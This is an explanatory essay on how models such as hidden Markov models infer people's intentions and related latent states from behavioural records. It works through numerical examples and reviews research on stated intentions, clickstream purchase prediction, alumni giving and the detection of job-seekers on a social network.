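# How Well Machines Can Infer People's Intentions from Their Behaviour

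## What counts as inferring an intention from behaviour?

Inferring an intention from behaviour means estimating what a person has committed to doing from a record of what they have already done. Firms, clinics, schools and developers of AI systems build statistical models for this and similar tasks. A retailer wants to know which visitors plan to buy, a networking site which members are looking for a new job, a clinic which patients are getting worse, and a school which pupils have understood fractions. Each starts from behavioural traces, the records that people leave by acting, such as clicks, purchases, phone movements and answers in a lesson. Some traces come from passive sensing, in which a phone or wearable device collects data without asking its owner anything. The analyst uses these traces to infer a latent state, a condition of the person that nobody observes.

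The retailer and the networking site try to infer intentions, or something close to them. The clinic and the school try to infer low mood and understanding of fractions, which are not intentions because neither is a plan. All four use the same methods, so it is easy to mistake a good result about one kind of state for a good result about another.

### Acts, intentions, preferences and neighbouring states

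Predicting an act is the least demanding of these tasks. An analyst can forecast that a customer will buy on Friday, and check the forecast on Saturday, without knowing the customer's reason for buying.

An intention is a person's commitment to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with the fullest account of this commitment. On Bratman's view, even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because the person can have it without having settled on acting. Someone who has settled on acting tends to stop reconsidering and start working out the means, so many intentions have visible effects before the intended act. For example, a person who intends to bake next week may buy flour and eggs this week. Other intentions have no visible effects. Someone may intend to write a book review but not yet have opened the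 book, or intend to post the bills on the way to work and forget. A record of the forgetful person's behaviour will look just like that of a person who never meant to post them. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work started much of the modern debate, held that in cases like this the person had the intention all along and the mistake was in failing to carry it out.

Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells Anscombe's example of a shopper who fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. An analyst with records of behaviour has the equivalent of the detective's list and wants the shopper's. If the shopper picks up the wrong tin, the detective's list can accurately record what is in the basket and still be wrong about what the shopper meant to buy.

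A preference is a comparison between options, and it shows in what a person would choose. Someone can prefer the sea to the mountains without planning to travel, and can choose against a preference for reasons that the record leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of Erna, a dinner guest whose host offers her the last apple in the basket or nothing. Out of politeness, she takes nothing. Had the basket held an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. The simplest rule for reading preferences off choices counts one option as at least as good as another whenever somebody picks it from a set containing both. Because Erna picks nothing in the first case and the apple in the second, the rule wrongly implies that she is indifferent between them. Some economists would reply that a preference is just a pattern of choice, so there is nothing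 further for the analyst to get wrong. That reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know what Erna would enjoy, and there are formal proofs that behaviour alone is not enough to determine preferences.

Mood, knowledge and attachment to a firm are related to intention. They make some acts more likely than others, but a person can be in any of these states without having decided anything. Knowledge tracing, which estimates what a student knows from their sequence of right and wrong answers, therefore infers a related state rather than an intention. In practice, these states differ in their ground truth, the independent measure used to check the inference. A symptom questionnaire can serve for mood and an exam for knowledge. For intention, the usual measures are the later act and the stated intention (what a person says they plan to do when asked), though neither is the intention itself.

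### Right about the act and wrong about the reason

A model can correctly predict what someone will do and still be wrong about what she intends. Suppose a commuter has caught the 8.10 bus every working day for two years, and a travel app with a record of these trips predicts a 97% chance that she will catch it on Monday. On Sunday evening she decides to start cycling to work. On Monday she is half awake and gets on the bus before she remembers the bicycle. The forecast was correct, but if the app's designers labelled it "plans to take the bus", that label was false from Sunday evening.

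The commuter is invented, but some evidence supports the mechanism. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, followed consumers over time and found, as they had predicted, that people with established habits of buying fast food, watching television news and taking the bus kept repeating them whatever they explicitly intended. Their explanation is that familiar surroundings trigger a practised response without a conscious decision. *Creature of Habit*, a paper on measuring habits by questionnaire, points out that a goal may well have started the behaviour, but the person no longer needs the goal once the habit has formed. The commuter's record may therefore reflect a real intention formed two years ago.

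Even when a forecast is right, the reason for the behaviour matters because it affects what people do when something changes. If the bus company moves a stop two streets away, a passenger who intends to take the bus will look for the new stop. A passenger who was just following a familiar route may not, even though the two had identical records until that morning. The reason also matters to anyone trying to help. If a commuter has decided to drop her habit of taking the bus, an app that sends her bus times supports that habit.

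People may make the same error when they watch each other. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that observers attribute behaviour to plans too often and to habits too rarely, perhaps because planning takes conscious attention and habit mostly doesn't. The paper leaves this hypothesis for future research to test.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A latent-state model is a statistical model that explains a sequence of observed acts by unobserved states that change over time. The hidden Markov model, or HMM, is a widely used kind. The mathematician Leonard Baum and colleagues developed it in the late 1960s, and engineers later used it for speech recognition. Few marketing researchers used it until the mid to late 2000s. *Hidden Markov Models in Marketing* (Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt, 2016) illustrates it with a customer who chooses between two brands, A and B.

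The obvious way to model such a customer is to let her last purchase stand for her current taste. A customer who bought B last time is a B customer. But she may have bought B because the shop had run out of A, or because she had a visitor from out of town who likes B. An HMM keeps the purchase and the preference apart and treats the purchase as noisy evidence about the preference. It needs these numbers:

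- starting probabilities, the chance that she begins in each state;
- transition probabilities, the chance of moving from each state to each other state, or of staying put, between one period and the next;
- the probability of each act in each state.

It also needs two simplifying assumptions: the next state depends only on the present state, and the act depends only on the state she is in at the time. The numbers in the two-brand example are as follows.

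| | "Prefers A" | "Prefers B" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of staying in this state | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of moving to the other state | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of buying A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of buying B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The starting probabilities here are the long-run shares. If 40% of customers prefer A, then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all customers leave that state each period and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% enter it, so the shares don't change. These shares are a reasonable starting point for a customer with a long history at the firm. For a new product, the analyst might instead start everybody in the lowest state.

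Now the customer buys A. There are two ways this could have come about. She prefers A and bought it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or she prefers B and bought A anyway, which has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The probability that she prefers A is the first path's share of the total:

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06) ≈ 0.84

Before her next purchase her preference may change. She prefers A in the next period if she preferred it already and stayed, or preferred B and moved:

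0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62

Then she buys B. Somebody who prefers A does that with probability 0.2, somebody who prefers B with probability 0.9, so the same calculation as before gives:

(0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.9) ≈ 0.27

One purchase of each brand has left her rather likely to prefer B. Had she bought A again, the figure would have been 0.93.

In this example, the analyst can be 84% sure of the customer's state after the first purchase, yet the chance that her next purchase is A is only 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.1, or about 53%. Confidence about a state and confidence about an act are different quantities, and a reader can infer little about one from the other. The estimate also becomes less informative over time. If the customer buys nothing more after that first A, the gap between the estimate and the long-run share of 0.4 halves every period. The estimate falls from 0.84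 to 0.62, 0.51 and then 0.46, at which point the analyst knows hardly more about her than about any other customer.

Later behaviour also changes the estimate. Once the analyst knows that she went on to buy B, the probability that she preferred A in the first period drops from 0.84 to 0.74. Statisticians call it filtering when an estimate uses only the data up to that point, and smoothing when it uses the whole record. A service that has to act today can only use filtering, so a figure based on smoothing will tend to overstate the service's accuracy.

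### The analyst names the states

That calculation doesn't depend on the label "prefers A". The numbers would be the same if the states were called 1 and 2, and the model would fit the data equally well if the two labels were swapped throughout. The calculation describes a state that people tend to stay in and in which they buy A 80% of the time. That state could be a preference, but it could equally be a habit or the effect of living next to a shop that seldom stocks B.

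The textbook names the states at the start of its brand example, but according to Netzer and colleagues, researchers in most marketing applications have worked out what the states mean by looking at the estimates. For example, a firm fits a model, finds a state in which customers buy often, and calls it "loyal". Loyalty is the firm's interpretation of that finding, and a customer with no car and only one supermarket within walking distance would be placed in the same state.

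Even the number of states is often chosen by how well the model fits the data. Netzer and colleagues list 32 marketing papers that use these models, without claiming that the list is complete, and theory determined the number of states in only ten of them. A state also may not mean the same thing for everyone. If the model gives each customer their own purchase probabilities, a "high" state for one customer may be quite different from a "high" state for another. If it gives all customers the same probabilities, some states may reflect differences between types of people when the analyst thinks they reflect change within a person.

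A label for a latent state is easier to justify when researchers start from a theory and the task leaves little room for other interpretations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which 93 children aged three to five had to sort cards by a new rule, for instance by shape after sorting by colour. The researchers assumed beforehand that the latent state was one of two strategies. They called a child still using the old rule a "perseverator" and a child using the new one a "switcher". In the fitted model, perseverators sorted almost every card wrongly and switchers sorted almost every card correctly. A perseverator had a 15% chance of becoming a switcher from one trial to the next, and switchers almost never went back. Reports from the children and the experimenters were also consistent with a sudden insight. "Switcher" is still a label that somebody chose,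 but it adds little to what the sorting shows, much less than "loyal" adds to what the purchases show.

### From weak checks to strong ones

The weakest evidence for an inferred state is that the model fits the data used to build it. Adding states always improves the raw fit, so analysts use criteria that subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. Different criteria can lead to different numbers of states. Netzer and colleagues generated artificial records for 1,080 business customers over 20 months, using three states. The three-state model scored best on one standard criterion, but a model with six states, the most they had tried, scored best on another.

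More worryingly, the same exercise showed that a model can produce a statistically significant effect that does not exist. The researchers had built the data so that visits from a sales representative had no immediate effect on a customer's spending and worked only by moving customers between states over time. Their basic model could not represent this. It produced a significant immediate effect in two of the three states and made customers look less likely to change than many of them were. The false effect disappeared when the researchers let visits change the transition probabilities and allowed for two types of customer. This richer model also fit the data better, but fit can only rank the models that somebody has thought of trying, and with real customers the true process is not known in advance.

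Predicting later acts is a better check. The analyst fits the model on the earlier months of data and compares its forecasts with what people did in the most recent months. A model that has only memorised its data will do badly. But the commuter's app passes this test easily, because passing only shows that a model has captured a regularity in behaviour, and habits are among the most regular behaviours.

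Finding out what someone intends requires asking them. A model's agreement with what people say they intend is stronger evidence than its agreement with what they do, because the two can differ. Had the app asked the commuter on Sunday night, she would have said "cycling", which would have revealed the error. But the question has to come at the right time, and people misjudge and misreport their own intentions, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

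The strongest check is whether acting on the inference benefits people in a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people either to a service that acts on the inference or to one that doesn't, and compare how the two groups fare. If a clinic phones the patients its model flags and they do better than patients who get no call, the calls might simply help everyone. A better design gives the other group the same number of calls but picks the recipients without the model. Unlike the other checks, such a trial measures how much the inference benefits the people it concerns. It still doesn't prove that the clinic has labelled the state correctly, since a model meant to detect relapse might be useful because it detects loneliness. For a claim about what people intend, the best evidence would be a trial together with agreement from the people themselves.

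### The usual measures

Published studies report accuracy in several ways, some of which sound more impressive than they are. One measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the ordering, so a model could halve every probability it produces and keep the same score.

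The base rate is how common a state or outcome is in a group. The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by the model who really have that state, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 customers plan to leave, and its model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. The model has caught 80% of the leavers and raised a false alarm for only 10% of the rest, but only about 30% of the 135 people it flagged plan to leave. At a firm where half the customers plan to leave, about 89% of the people flagged by a model with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would be leavers.

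A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Calibration is fairly easy to check for acts. In the two-brand example, one can count how many of the customers given a 53% chance of buying A do buy it. The 84% is harder to check because it is the probability of a preference, which nobody can observe. Checking it requires some separate ground truth, such as a survey.

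### Accuracy, stability and transfer

An inference can pass all these checks on the day of the study and still be of little use a year later or in the next town. Any claim that a model can infer what people intend should therefore be tested for accuracy and stability. An inference is accurate if it agrees with a ground truth suited to the state being inferred, at the base rate the user will face. Its stability is how long it stays true, which depends on both the person, whose plans may change overnight, and the model, which describes customers as they were when the data was collected.

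Transfer means keeping accuracy on people, places or platforms that the model was not built on. The two-brand model would fail to transfer to a second shop where B is often out of stock, so that customers who prefer B buy A 40% of the time instead of 10%. A purchase of A there should raise the probability that the customer prefers A from 0.4 to 0.57, but the model built on the first shop would still raise it to 0.84.

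## How well do people's own stated intentions predict what they do?

Researchers often check a model's inference about an intention against what people say they plan to do, as they have with job-seekers and online learners. This treats the survey answers as the ground truth, but those answers have errors of their own, and the size of the errors limits what any check on a model can show. If half the people who say they will exercise never do, a model that inferred everyone's intentions perfectly would still score poorly against the gym's attendance records. If some people answered without much thought, a model that matched their answers might have learned only how people fill in forms.

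### Plans to buy

Market researchers typically ask consumers how likely they are to buy a product within a given number of months, on a five-point scale from "definitely will not buy" to "definitely will buy". In one study, between 70% and 90% of market research clients said they regularly used such answers. In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, Morwitz (2012) reviewed about 60 years of research on these questions and concluded that the answers predict sales, but imperfectly. A family that plans to replace its car within six months may have to spend the money on the house, or may find that the manufacturer has delayed the model it wanted. Less often, a family with no such plan buys a car because the old one has broken down.

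A firm can also forecast sales from past sales, so a fair test of stated intentions is whether they improve on that forecast. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) ran this test in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, using three data sets on cars, from France and the United States, and one on American wireless telephone service. They used four methods to turn survey answers into sales forecasts. In every data set, all four methods were more accurate than extending the past sales trend, and combining them gave an error about a third lower than the trend forecast's.

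That is a good result for surveys, but Armstrong and colleagues had picked cars and wireless service because they expected intentions to work well there. Lee, Elango and Schnaars had earlier studied cars and houses and found very little support for forecasting from buying intentions. A forecast of total sales can also be right when many individual answers are wrong, because families who said they would buy but didn't partly offset families who said they wouldn't but did. Errors don't cancel out this way when an app acts on an inference about one person.

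Intentions should predict best when the purchase matters to the buyer, the buyer has a plan and the means to carry it out, and the plan is unlikely to change. An expensive purchase in the next few months meets these conditions, but a chocolate bar doesn't, because few people plan to buy one, though many could correctly say that they will probably buy one this month. In *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, Kalwani and Silk (1982) found that each step up the intention scale went with about the same rise in buying for durable goods, while for branded packaged goods the scale had a threshold, so a one-point difference meant more in one part of it than in another.

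Stated intentions to buy are less reliable predictors of purchases when a product is really new. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy really new products than improved versions of existing ones. They also followed through less often on their intentions to buy the really new products, and this difference grew with time.

### Plans to exercise, eat well and so on

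Psychologists have measured the link between intentions and behaviour by asking each person what they intend and later recording what they do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives 0.42 across 465 studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour that stated intentions account for, about 28% and 18% respectively.

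Intentions correlate with later behaviour partly because people intend to go on doing what they already do. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the average correlation was 0.22. This lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to add a survey to a model built on behavioural traces, because the traces already record past behaviour.

Correlations also don't show whether intentions cause behaviour. Living next to a swimming pool, for example, might make people both plan to swim and swim. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a comparison group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Treatments that raised intentions more also tended to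 raise behaviour more (the correlation between the two effects was 0.57).

Intentions probably don't account for the whole 0.36. In 15 further experiments, the treatments hardly changed intentions (0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20, perhaps because the treatments also made people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. Later meta-analyses agree that behaviour changes less than intentions do, but differ on how much less. Conner and Norman describe two of them. In one, which covered 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In the other, which covered 25 experiments on activity or diet, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

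### Who makes up the gap

Someone can intend to act and not do it, or act without having intended to. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* lays out all four combinations of intention and action and gives the names psychologists use for them. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, half of those who intend to act do so, and so do a tenth of those who don't intend to. The groups differ only in that 700 people in one intend to exercise, while 100 in the other intend to buy a car.

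| | Exercise | New car |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to and did ("inclined actors") | 350 | 50 |
| Intended to and didn't ("inclined abstainers") | 350 | 50 |
| Didn't intend to but did ("disinclined actors") | 30 | 90 |
| Didn't intend to and didn't ("disinclined abstainers") | 270 | 810 |

In the exercise group, nearly all the mismatches are people who meant to exercise and didn't. Sheeran and Webb report the same pattern in real data, where these "inclined abstainers" are mainly responsible for the gap between intention and behaviour. In the car group, most of the mismatches are people who bought without planning to, and they account for 90 of the 140 sales. Armstrong and colleagues note that in many surveys, too, most purchases come from people who had reported no plan to buy, because there are so many people without a plan. Both patterns can occur with the same rates of follow-through,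 depending on how common the intention is.

The table also shows how well a model could predict behaviour from intentions alone. If it identified every one of these intentions correctly and ranked people on nothing else, its AUC for what they went on to do would be only 0.68 for exercise and 0.65 for cars. A model would need other information, such as whose car is about to break down, to score higher.

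### Asking changes what people do

Surveys may also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. People asked whether they will buy a car or a personal computer are more likely to buy one than similar people who were not asked. In an experiment on voting, voter rolls showed that people asked about their intentions were more likely to register and to vote. People also tend to overstate how likely they are to do something admirable, but they then become more likely to do it, which partly corrects the error.

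Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz compared customers who had taken part in a survey with similar customers who hadn't, and found a stronger link between intention and purchase among those surveyed. They call this self-generated validity. If answering a survey raises the share of people who follow through on their intention to exercise from 50% to 60%, the researcher will report 60%, which is true only of people who have answered the survey. A model validated on those people will look more accurate than it will be for the far larger number of users who haven't been surveyed.

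Researchers can correct for this effect by also following a comparable group that they don't survey, but Sun and Morwitz (2010) point out in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* that few studies do. The effect is smaller among people who have experience with the product, so a correction based on first-time buyers may be too large for regular customers.

### Blocked intentions or improvised answers?

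One possible explanation for the gap between stated intentions and behaviour is that people do have the intentions they report but forget them, meet obstacles or change their minds. Another is that some respondents have no settled intention and make up an answer because they are asked for one.

People can fail to act on a real intention because they forget it. In a laboratory experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Obstacles also seem to matter. Intentions to do something healthy predict behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal takes more effort when a person has less time and fewer resources. The experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions also favour the first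 reading. If the answers were mostly improvised, there would be no particular reason to expect a treatment that changed them to change behaviour too.

There is also good evidence that people improvise answers. Sun and Morwitz cite research showing that when a question takes effort to answer, some people choose the first answer that seems reasonable or agree with whatever the question asserts. Without a "don't know" option, people who have no definite answer may pick one at random. Sun and Morwitz built this into a statistical model of car and computer purchases. In the model, each respondent has some chance of improvising an answer unrelated to her true intention, and she reports the higher of the two. Someone who will probably not buy, but who improvises "probably will", therefore counts as a likely buyer.

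Sun and Morwitz's full model also allowed for changes in circumstances after the survey and for an imperfect link between intention and purchase, and it predicted individual purchases better than earlier models. We can't tell from this how many answers people improvised, because the model makes several corrections at once. The researchers say the model probably doesn't describe how people arrive at their answers.

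Asking the same person twice is a better way to tell the two readings apart, because an improvised answer may change, whereas an intention that someone merely forgot to carry out should not. Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour among people whose intentions were stable, and 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. Improvised answers could explain the weaker correlation, but so could genuine changes of mind. A second interview after a day or two would separate these explanations better than one after several months, because people would have had less time to change their minds. The stable group is more informative because few of its answers are likely to have been improvised, yet intentions still left about 64% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

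Some of the gap between intentions and behaviour would remain even if every respondent were honest, thoughtful and consistent. A man who thinks there is a 60% chance that he will buy a car this year can reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether he intends to. If he and others like him have judged their chances correctly, four in ten of them won't buy. Asking for a probability captures this uncertainty, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out. It also picks up people who have no plan to buy a car but know that their old one is failing. Stated probabilities have explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchase rates as yes-or-no intentions.

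The first reading fits familiar behaviours such as exercise fairly well. The second is more plausible for new products, because people often exaggerate how much they will want something they have never used. The difference matters when we score a model's inferences. Suppose a model correctly infers that a woman intends to join the gym near her office, but the gym closes before she can join. The model's inference would match her survey answer but not the gym's membership list. The survey is the better test of whether the model can infer intentions.

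Suppose instead that she had never thought about gyms and ticked "probably will" to get to the end of the form. A model that predicted she wouldn't join would be marked wrong against the survey, even though its prediction matched her plans better than her answer did. Whether she later joins is a better test in this case. But a model can pass that kind of test without inferring the person's intention, as it would by predicting that the commuter who had decided to cycle would catch the bus out of habit. Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that as people gain experience with a behaviour, their intentions first predict it better, because they become more stable, and then less well, as habit takes over. So the longer someone's record, the more likely a model is to be able to predict her acts without inferring what she intends.

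A validation study can guard against both mistakes by asking people twice for the probability that they will do something, then recording whether they do it. If a model's inferences match the answers that stayed the same but often mispredict what people do, the model has probably detected intentions that people failed to carry out. If they predict what people do but don't match those answers, it has more likely detected habits or circumstances.

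## How accurately can firms infer what customers intend?

A firm can't survey every customer, so it has to infer their intentions from what they bought, clicked on or gave. Most researchers who build models for firms check them against the customer's next purchase, click or gift, which is an act rather than an intention. A few have also asked customers what they intended.

### Predicting a purchase from a visit

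In *Modeling Online Browsing and Path Analysis Using Clickstream Data*, Montgomery, Li, Srinivasan and colleagues (2004) used the order in which visitors opened pages on a major online bookseller's site to predict who would buy. After six page views, their model predicted buyers with more than 40% accuracy, compared with 7% for a prediction that ignored the visitor's path.

These figures describe how well the model picks out buyers, not the share of all visits it classified correctly, which would be a poor measure because so few visitors buy. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 visitors buy, and that a model flags 70 visitors as buyers and is right about 28 of them, or 40%. It has wrongly flagged 42 people and missed 42 buyers, so it is right about 916 visitors, or roughly 92%. A model that always predicted "won't buy" would be right about 930, or 93%. The shop would still much prefer the first model,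 because the people it flags are almost six times as likely to buy as the average visitor. But most of the people it flags leave without buying, and the 40% figure would be lower at a shop where a smaller share of visitors buy.

The path matters because two visitors can reach the same page for different reasons, one by typing in a title a friend recommended and the other by drifting there from the bestseller list. At the bookseller, models that predicted the next page from the current page alone did badly, and adding memory of earlier pages was crucial. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that paths may reflect a user's goals. That is plausible, but they checked their forecasts against purchases, and some of the accuracy may come simply from the fact that a visitor with a book in the basket by the sixth page has already started buying it.

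A purchase is also an imperfect test of whether a visitor intends to buy. Moe and Fader (2004) describe a way of sorting store visits by the shopper's motive and how soon they might buy. "Directed buyers" arrive with a specific product in mind and seldom leave without buying. Other visitors also search with a goal but are still deliberating. If a woman decides to buy a camera, compares three the following Monday and buys one on Saturday, she counts as a non-buyer on Monday. A model that inferred on Monday that she intended to buy would be scored as wrong, even though it was correct.

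A firm that only wants to know how much stock to order can get a good sales forecast even when many of the guesses about individual customers are wrong, as with surveys about cars. Carnegie Mellon University's *Tepper School Study* describes a more recent clickstream model that cut errors in sales forecasts by 10–30% compared with traditional methods.

### Attachment to a university

In *A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics*, Netzer, Lattin and Srinivasan (2008) used records of alumni gifts to a university to try to infer the strength of each person's relationship with it, a latent state that lasts longer than a shopping trip. This attachment differs from an intention to give, because a graduate can be fond of her old university and have no plan to donate in the year she buys a house.

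Their hidden Markov model sorted alumni into three relationship states. The chance of moving between states depended on what had happened to the person, whereas in the two-brand example it was the same in every period. A reunion, for instance, could move someone into a different state and affect their gifts for years afterwards. The model predicted gifts in a hold-out sample better than the alternatives did. The researchers also checked the inferred states against alumni's answers to a survey about the relationship, which they had not used to build the model.

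The estimated effect of reunions is harder to trust. People who are already warming to their university are probably more likely to go to a reunion, so a model based only on attendance and gifts may attribute that earlier change to the reunion. To separate the two, the university would have to invite only a random selection of alumni.

### Finding the job-seekers

In the most informative study of this kind, *Using Social Network Activity Data to Identify and Target Job Seekers*, Ebbes and Netzer (2021) worked with a large social network on which recruiters pay to contact members. The company wants to know which members are looking for a job, but most job-seekers don't announce it. In August 2010 it asked a random sample of members to describe their job search, and 2,814 of those who answered had long enough activity records for the study. The records covered the 14 months from April 2010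 to May 2011.

| Answer | Share of users | Used the job-search tool that month | Updated their profile that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in current job, not interested | 21% | 6% | 25% |
| Not looking, but would discuss a job with a recruiter | 43% | 9% | 22% |
| Thinking about changing jobs | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| Casually looking | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| Actively looking | 11% | 48% | 48% |

The last two answers come closest to an intention to change jobs. Someone who "would discuss" a job is open to an offer but has not committed to anything.

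Treating everyone who used the job-search tool as a job-seeker would have missed 52% of the people who said they were actively looking. It would also have flagged many of the wrong people, since the table implies that only about a third of those who used the tool that month were actively looking and another third said they weren't looking at all. The group who weren't looking is so large because 64% of members gave one of the first two answers.

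Ebbes and Netzer therefore combined nine measures of activity, such as page views, searches and invitations to connect. Active job seekers viewed more than twice as many pages as other users and sent more invitations, though they didn't receive more. Changes over time were also informative. Among people who said in August that they were looking for a job, profile updates had begun to rise before August and fell back afterwards.

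The researchers adapted the hidden Markov model in two ways. They gave each user a personal baseline for some of the measures, so that the model would be less likely to mistake someone who is always on the site for a job-seeker. They also tied the hidden states to users' survey answers. Most months of data showed only a user's activity, but the survey month also included her answer. If she answered "actively looking", one version of the model gave her no chance of moving into a state that didn't match that answer. Another version only lowered the chance, because people can give careless or insincere answers.

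This gives the labels a much better basis than an analyst's impression that frequent buyers must be "loyal". It also lets one answer cover more than one pattern of behaviour. One version of the model divided uninterested users into two groups. One group hardly used the site. The other used it about as much as casual job-seekers did but rarely searched for jobs, so a model based on overall activity could easily have misclassified them as job-seekers.

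Even so, the link between answers and activity was weak. In the version that allowed for errors, a user's answer cut the weight of the states that didn't match it by only about half, whereas perfect agreement would have cut it to zero. Perhaps many of the answers were unreliable, or people looking for a job behave much like people who aren't.

#### The test on new users

Of the original 2,814 users, 491 also answered a second survey in June 2011. Ebbes and Netzer fitted their models on 400 of these people and tested them on the other 91. In the hardest test, the models predicted people's June answers without using any of those people's own answers. This test is also the closest to practice, since the network has millions of members and can survey only a few of them.

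For these 91 people, the latent-state models had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.60 on both surveys. The network had looked for job-seekers using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A random forest had AUCs of 0.61 on the first survey and 0.58 on the second, so the two methods performed about equally well by this measure.

The latent-state models did better than the random forest on the Jaccard index. For each of the five answers, this index measures how many of the people placed in that category by the model, the survey or both were placed there by both, as a share. On the June survey, the latent-state models averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, and the random forest averaged 0.10. Even for the best model, then, the overlap averaged only about a fifth.

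Ebbes and Netzer conclude that their models predict job-seeking better than the alternatives, and they reached the same conclusion when they split the data in other ways. But if about 11% of the 91 test users were actively looking for a job, that is only ten people, too few for differences of a few hundredths between AUCs to mean much.

The latent-state model had a clearer advantage in detecting when people started looking for a job. The second survey asked job-seekers how long they had been looking, so the researchers could compare months of searching with earlier months for the same people. On average, the model gave these users a 21% chance of being active seekers while they were searching and a 10% chance before they started. The random forest's estimates barely differed, at 16% and 15%. Still, 21% is low for people who had said they were looking, and the network couldn't use it to conclude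 with any confidence that a particular member wanted a new job.

There is also reason to expect worse results for other members, because people who answered both surveys were more active on the site than people who answered only the first, and members who seldom log in leave little data. Being asked about a job search may also have prompted some people to start one. Ebbes and Netzer couldn't check this by comparing surveyed users with unsurveyed ones, since they had records only for people who had answered. They reply that activity didn't jump after the survey among users who said they weren't looking. This is somewhat reassuring, but the question was least likely to prompt a search among those users.

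### How a weak ranking raised profits

Ebbes and Netzer also report that using their model to target recruiters' messages would have raised the profit from those messages by 29%. This gain needs some explanation, because an AUC of 0.6 is not far above guessing.

The profit figure comes from a second set of 1,621 users, to whom recruiters had sent 864 messages over a year. A message cost the recruiter $10, but the network credited the money back if the recipient didn't reply within seven days. The researchers ranked these past messages by the model's estimate of how likely the recipient was to be looking for a job, and then counted the replies to the top 100. There were 47, compared with an average of 36.5 per 100 messages, so the network earned $4.70 per message on the top 100 instead of the average $3.65.

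This is partly because the AUC measured a harder task. It averaged over every pair of the five answers, so confusing "would discuss" with "thinking about", which a recruiter can tolerate, lowered a model's score as much as confusing "not interested" with "actively looking".

The AUC also measures how well the whole list is ordered, whereas the campaign used only the top of it. If the scores of people who reply and people who don't follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of just 0.57 for replies would be enough to raise the reply rate in the top 100 from 37% to 47%. The gain is large relative to what the network was earning, but 53 of the 100 people still didn't reply.

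Those 53 mistakes did little harm, though the network earned nothing from the unanswered messages. If an employer used the same ranking to predict which staff were about to leave and stopped training them, each mistake would deny training to someone who had meant to stay.

The 29% is also uncertain. A random draw of 100 of these messages would get 47 or more replies about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its true size could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The model had also used these users' own survey answers, which it wouldn't have for most members. The AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 came from people whose answers it had not used.

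More importantly, the extra replies don't show that the model had found the job-seekers. In the month of the second group's survey, recruiters sent 72 messages, so we can compare replies with what the recipients had said about themselves. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| What the recipient had said | Messages | Replies | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 14 | 2 | 14% |
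| Would discuss, or thinking about it | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| Casually or actively looking | 18 | 6 | 33% |

People who were looking for a job replied only slightly more often than people who were open to one. If the network had known who was looking and kept only the messages to them, the reply rate would have risen from 29% to 33%. In most months, the model achieved a larger improvement without data on who was looking.

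These counts are tiny, so the comparison may be misleading. The model could also have raised the reply rate without detecting job-seekers. Its top 100 may have included many people who used the site often and were therefore more likely to see a message within a week. Ranking the same 864 messages by the recipient's page views would show how much of the gain this explains.

Latent-state models can predict some outcomes well, despite the modest AUCs above. *I Will Survive* (Naumzik, Feuerriegel and Weinmann, 2022) used one to predict which of 921 restaurants in Phoenix, Arizona, would close, based on 64,887 customer ratings. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of closures caught and the share of survivors correctly identified, was 78% for this model, 72% for conventional machine learning and about 50% for the restaurant's mean rating. Guessing would score 50%. However, the latent state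 described a business rather than anyone's intention, and closure is a definite event to predict.

### Has a silent customer left?

Customers often leave without notifying the firm. A phone subscriber has to cancel, but someone who is finished with a bookshop just stops going. The shop's records show only a growing gap since her last purchase, which could also mean that she is still reading the books she bought then.

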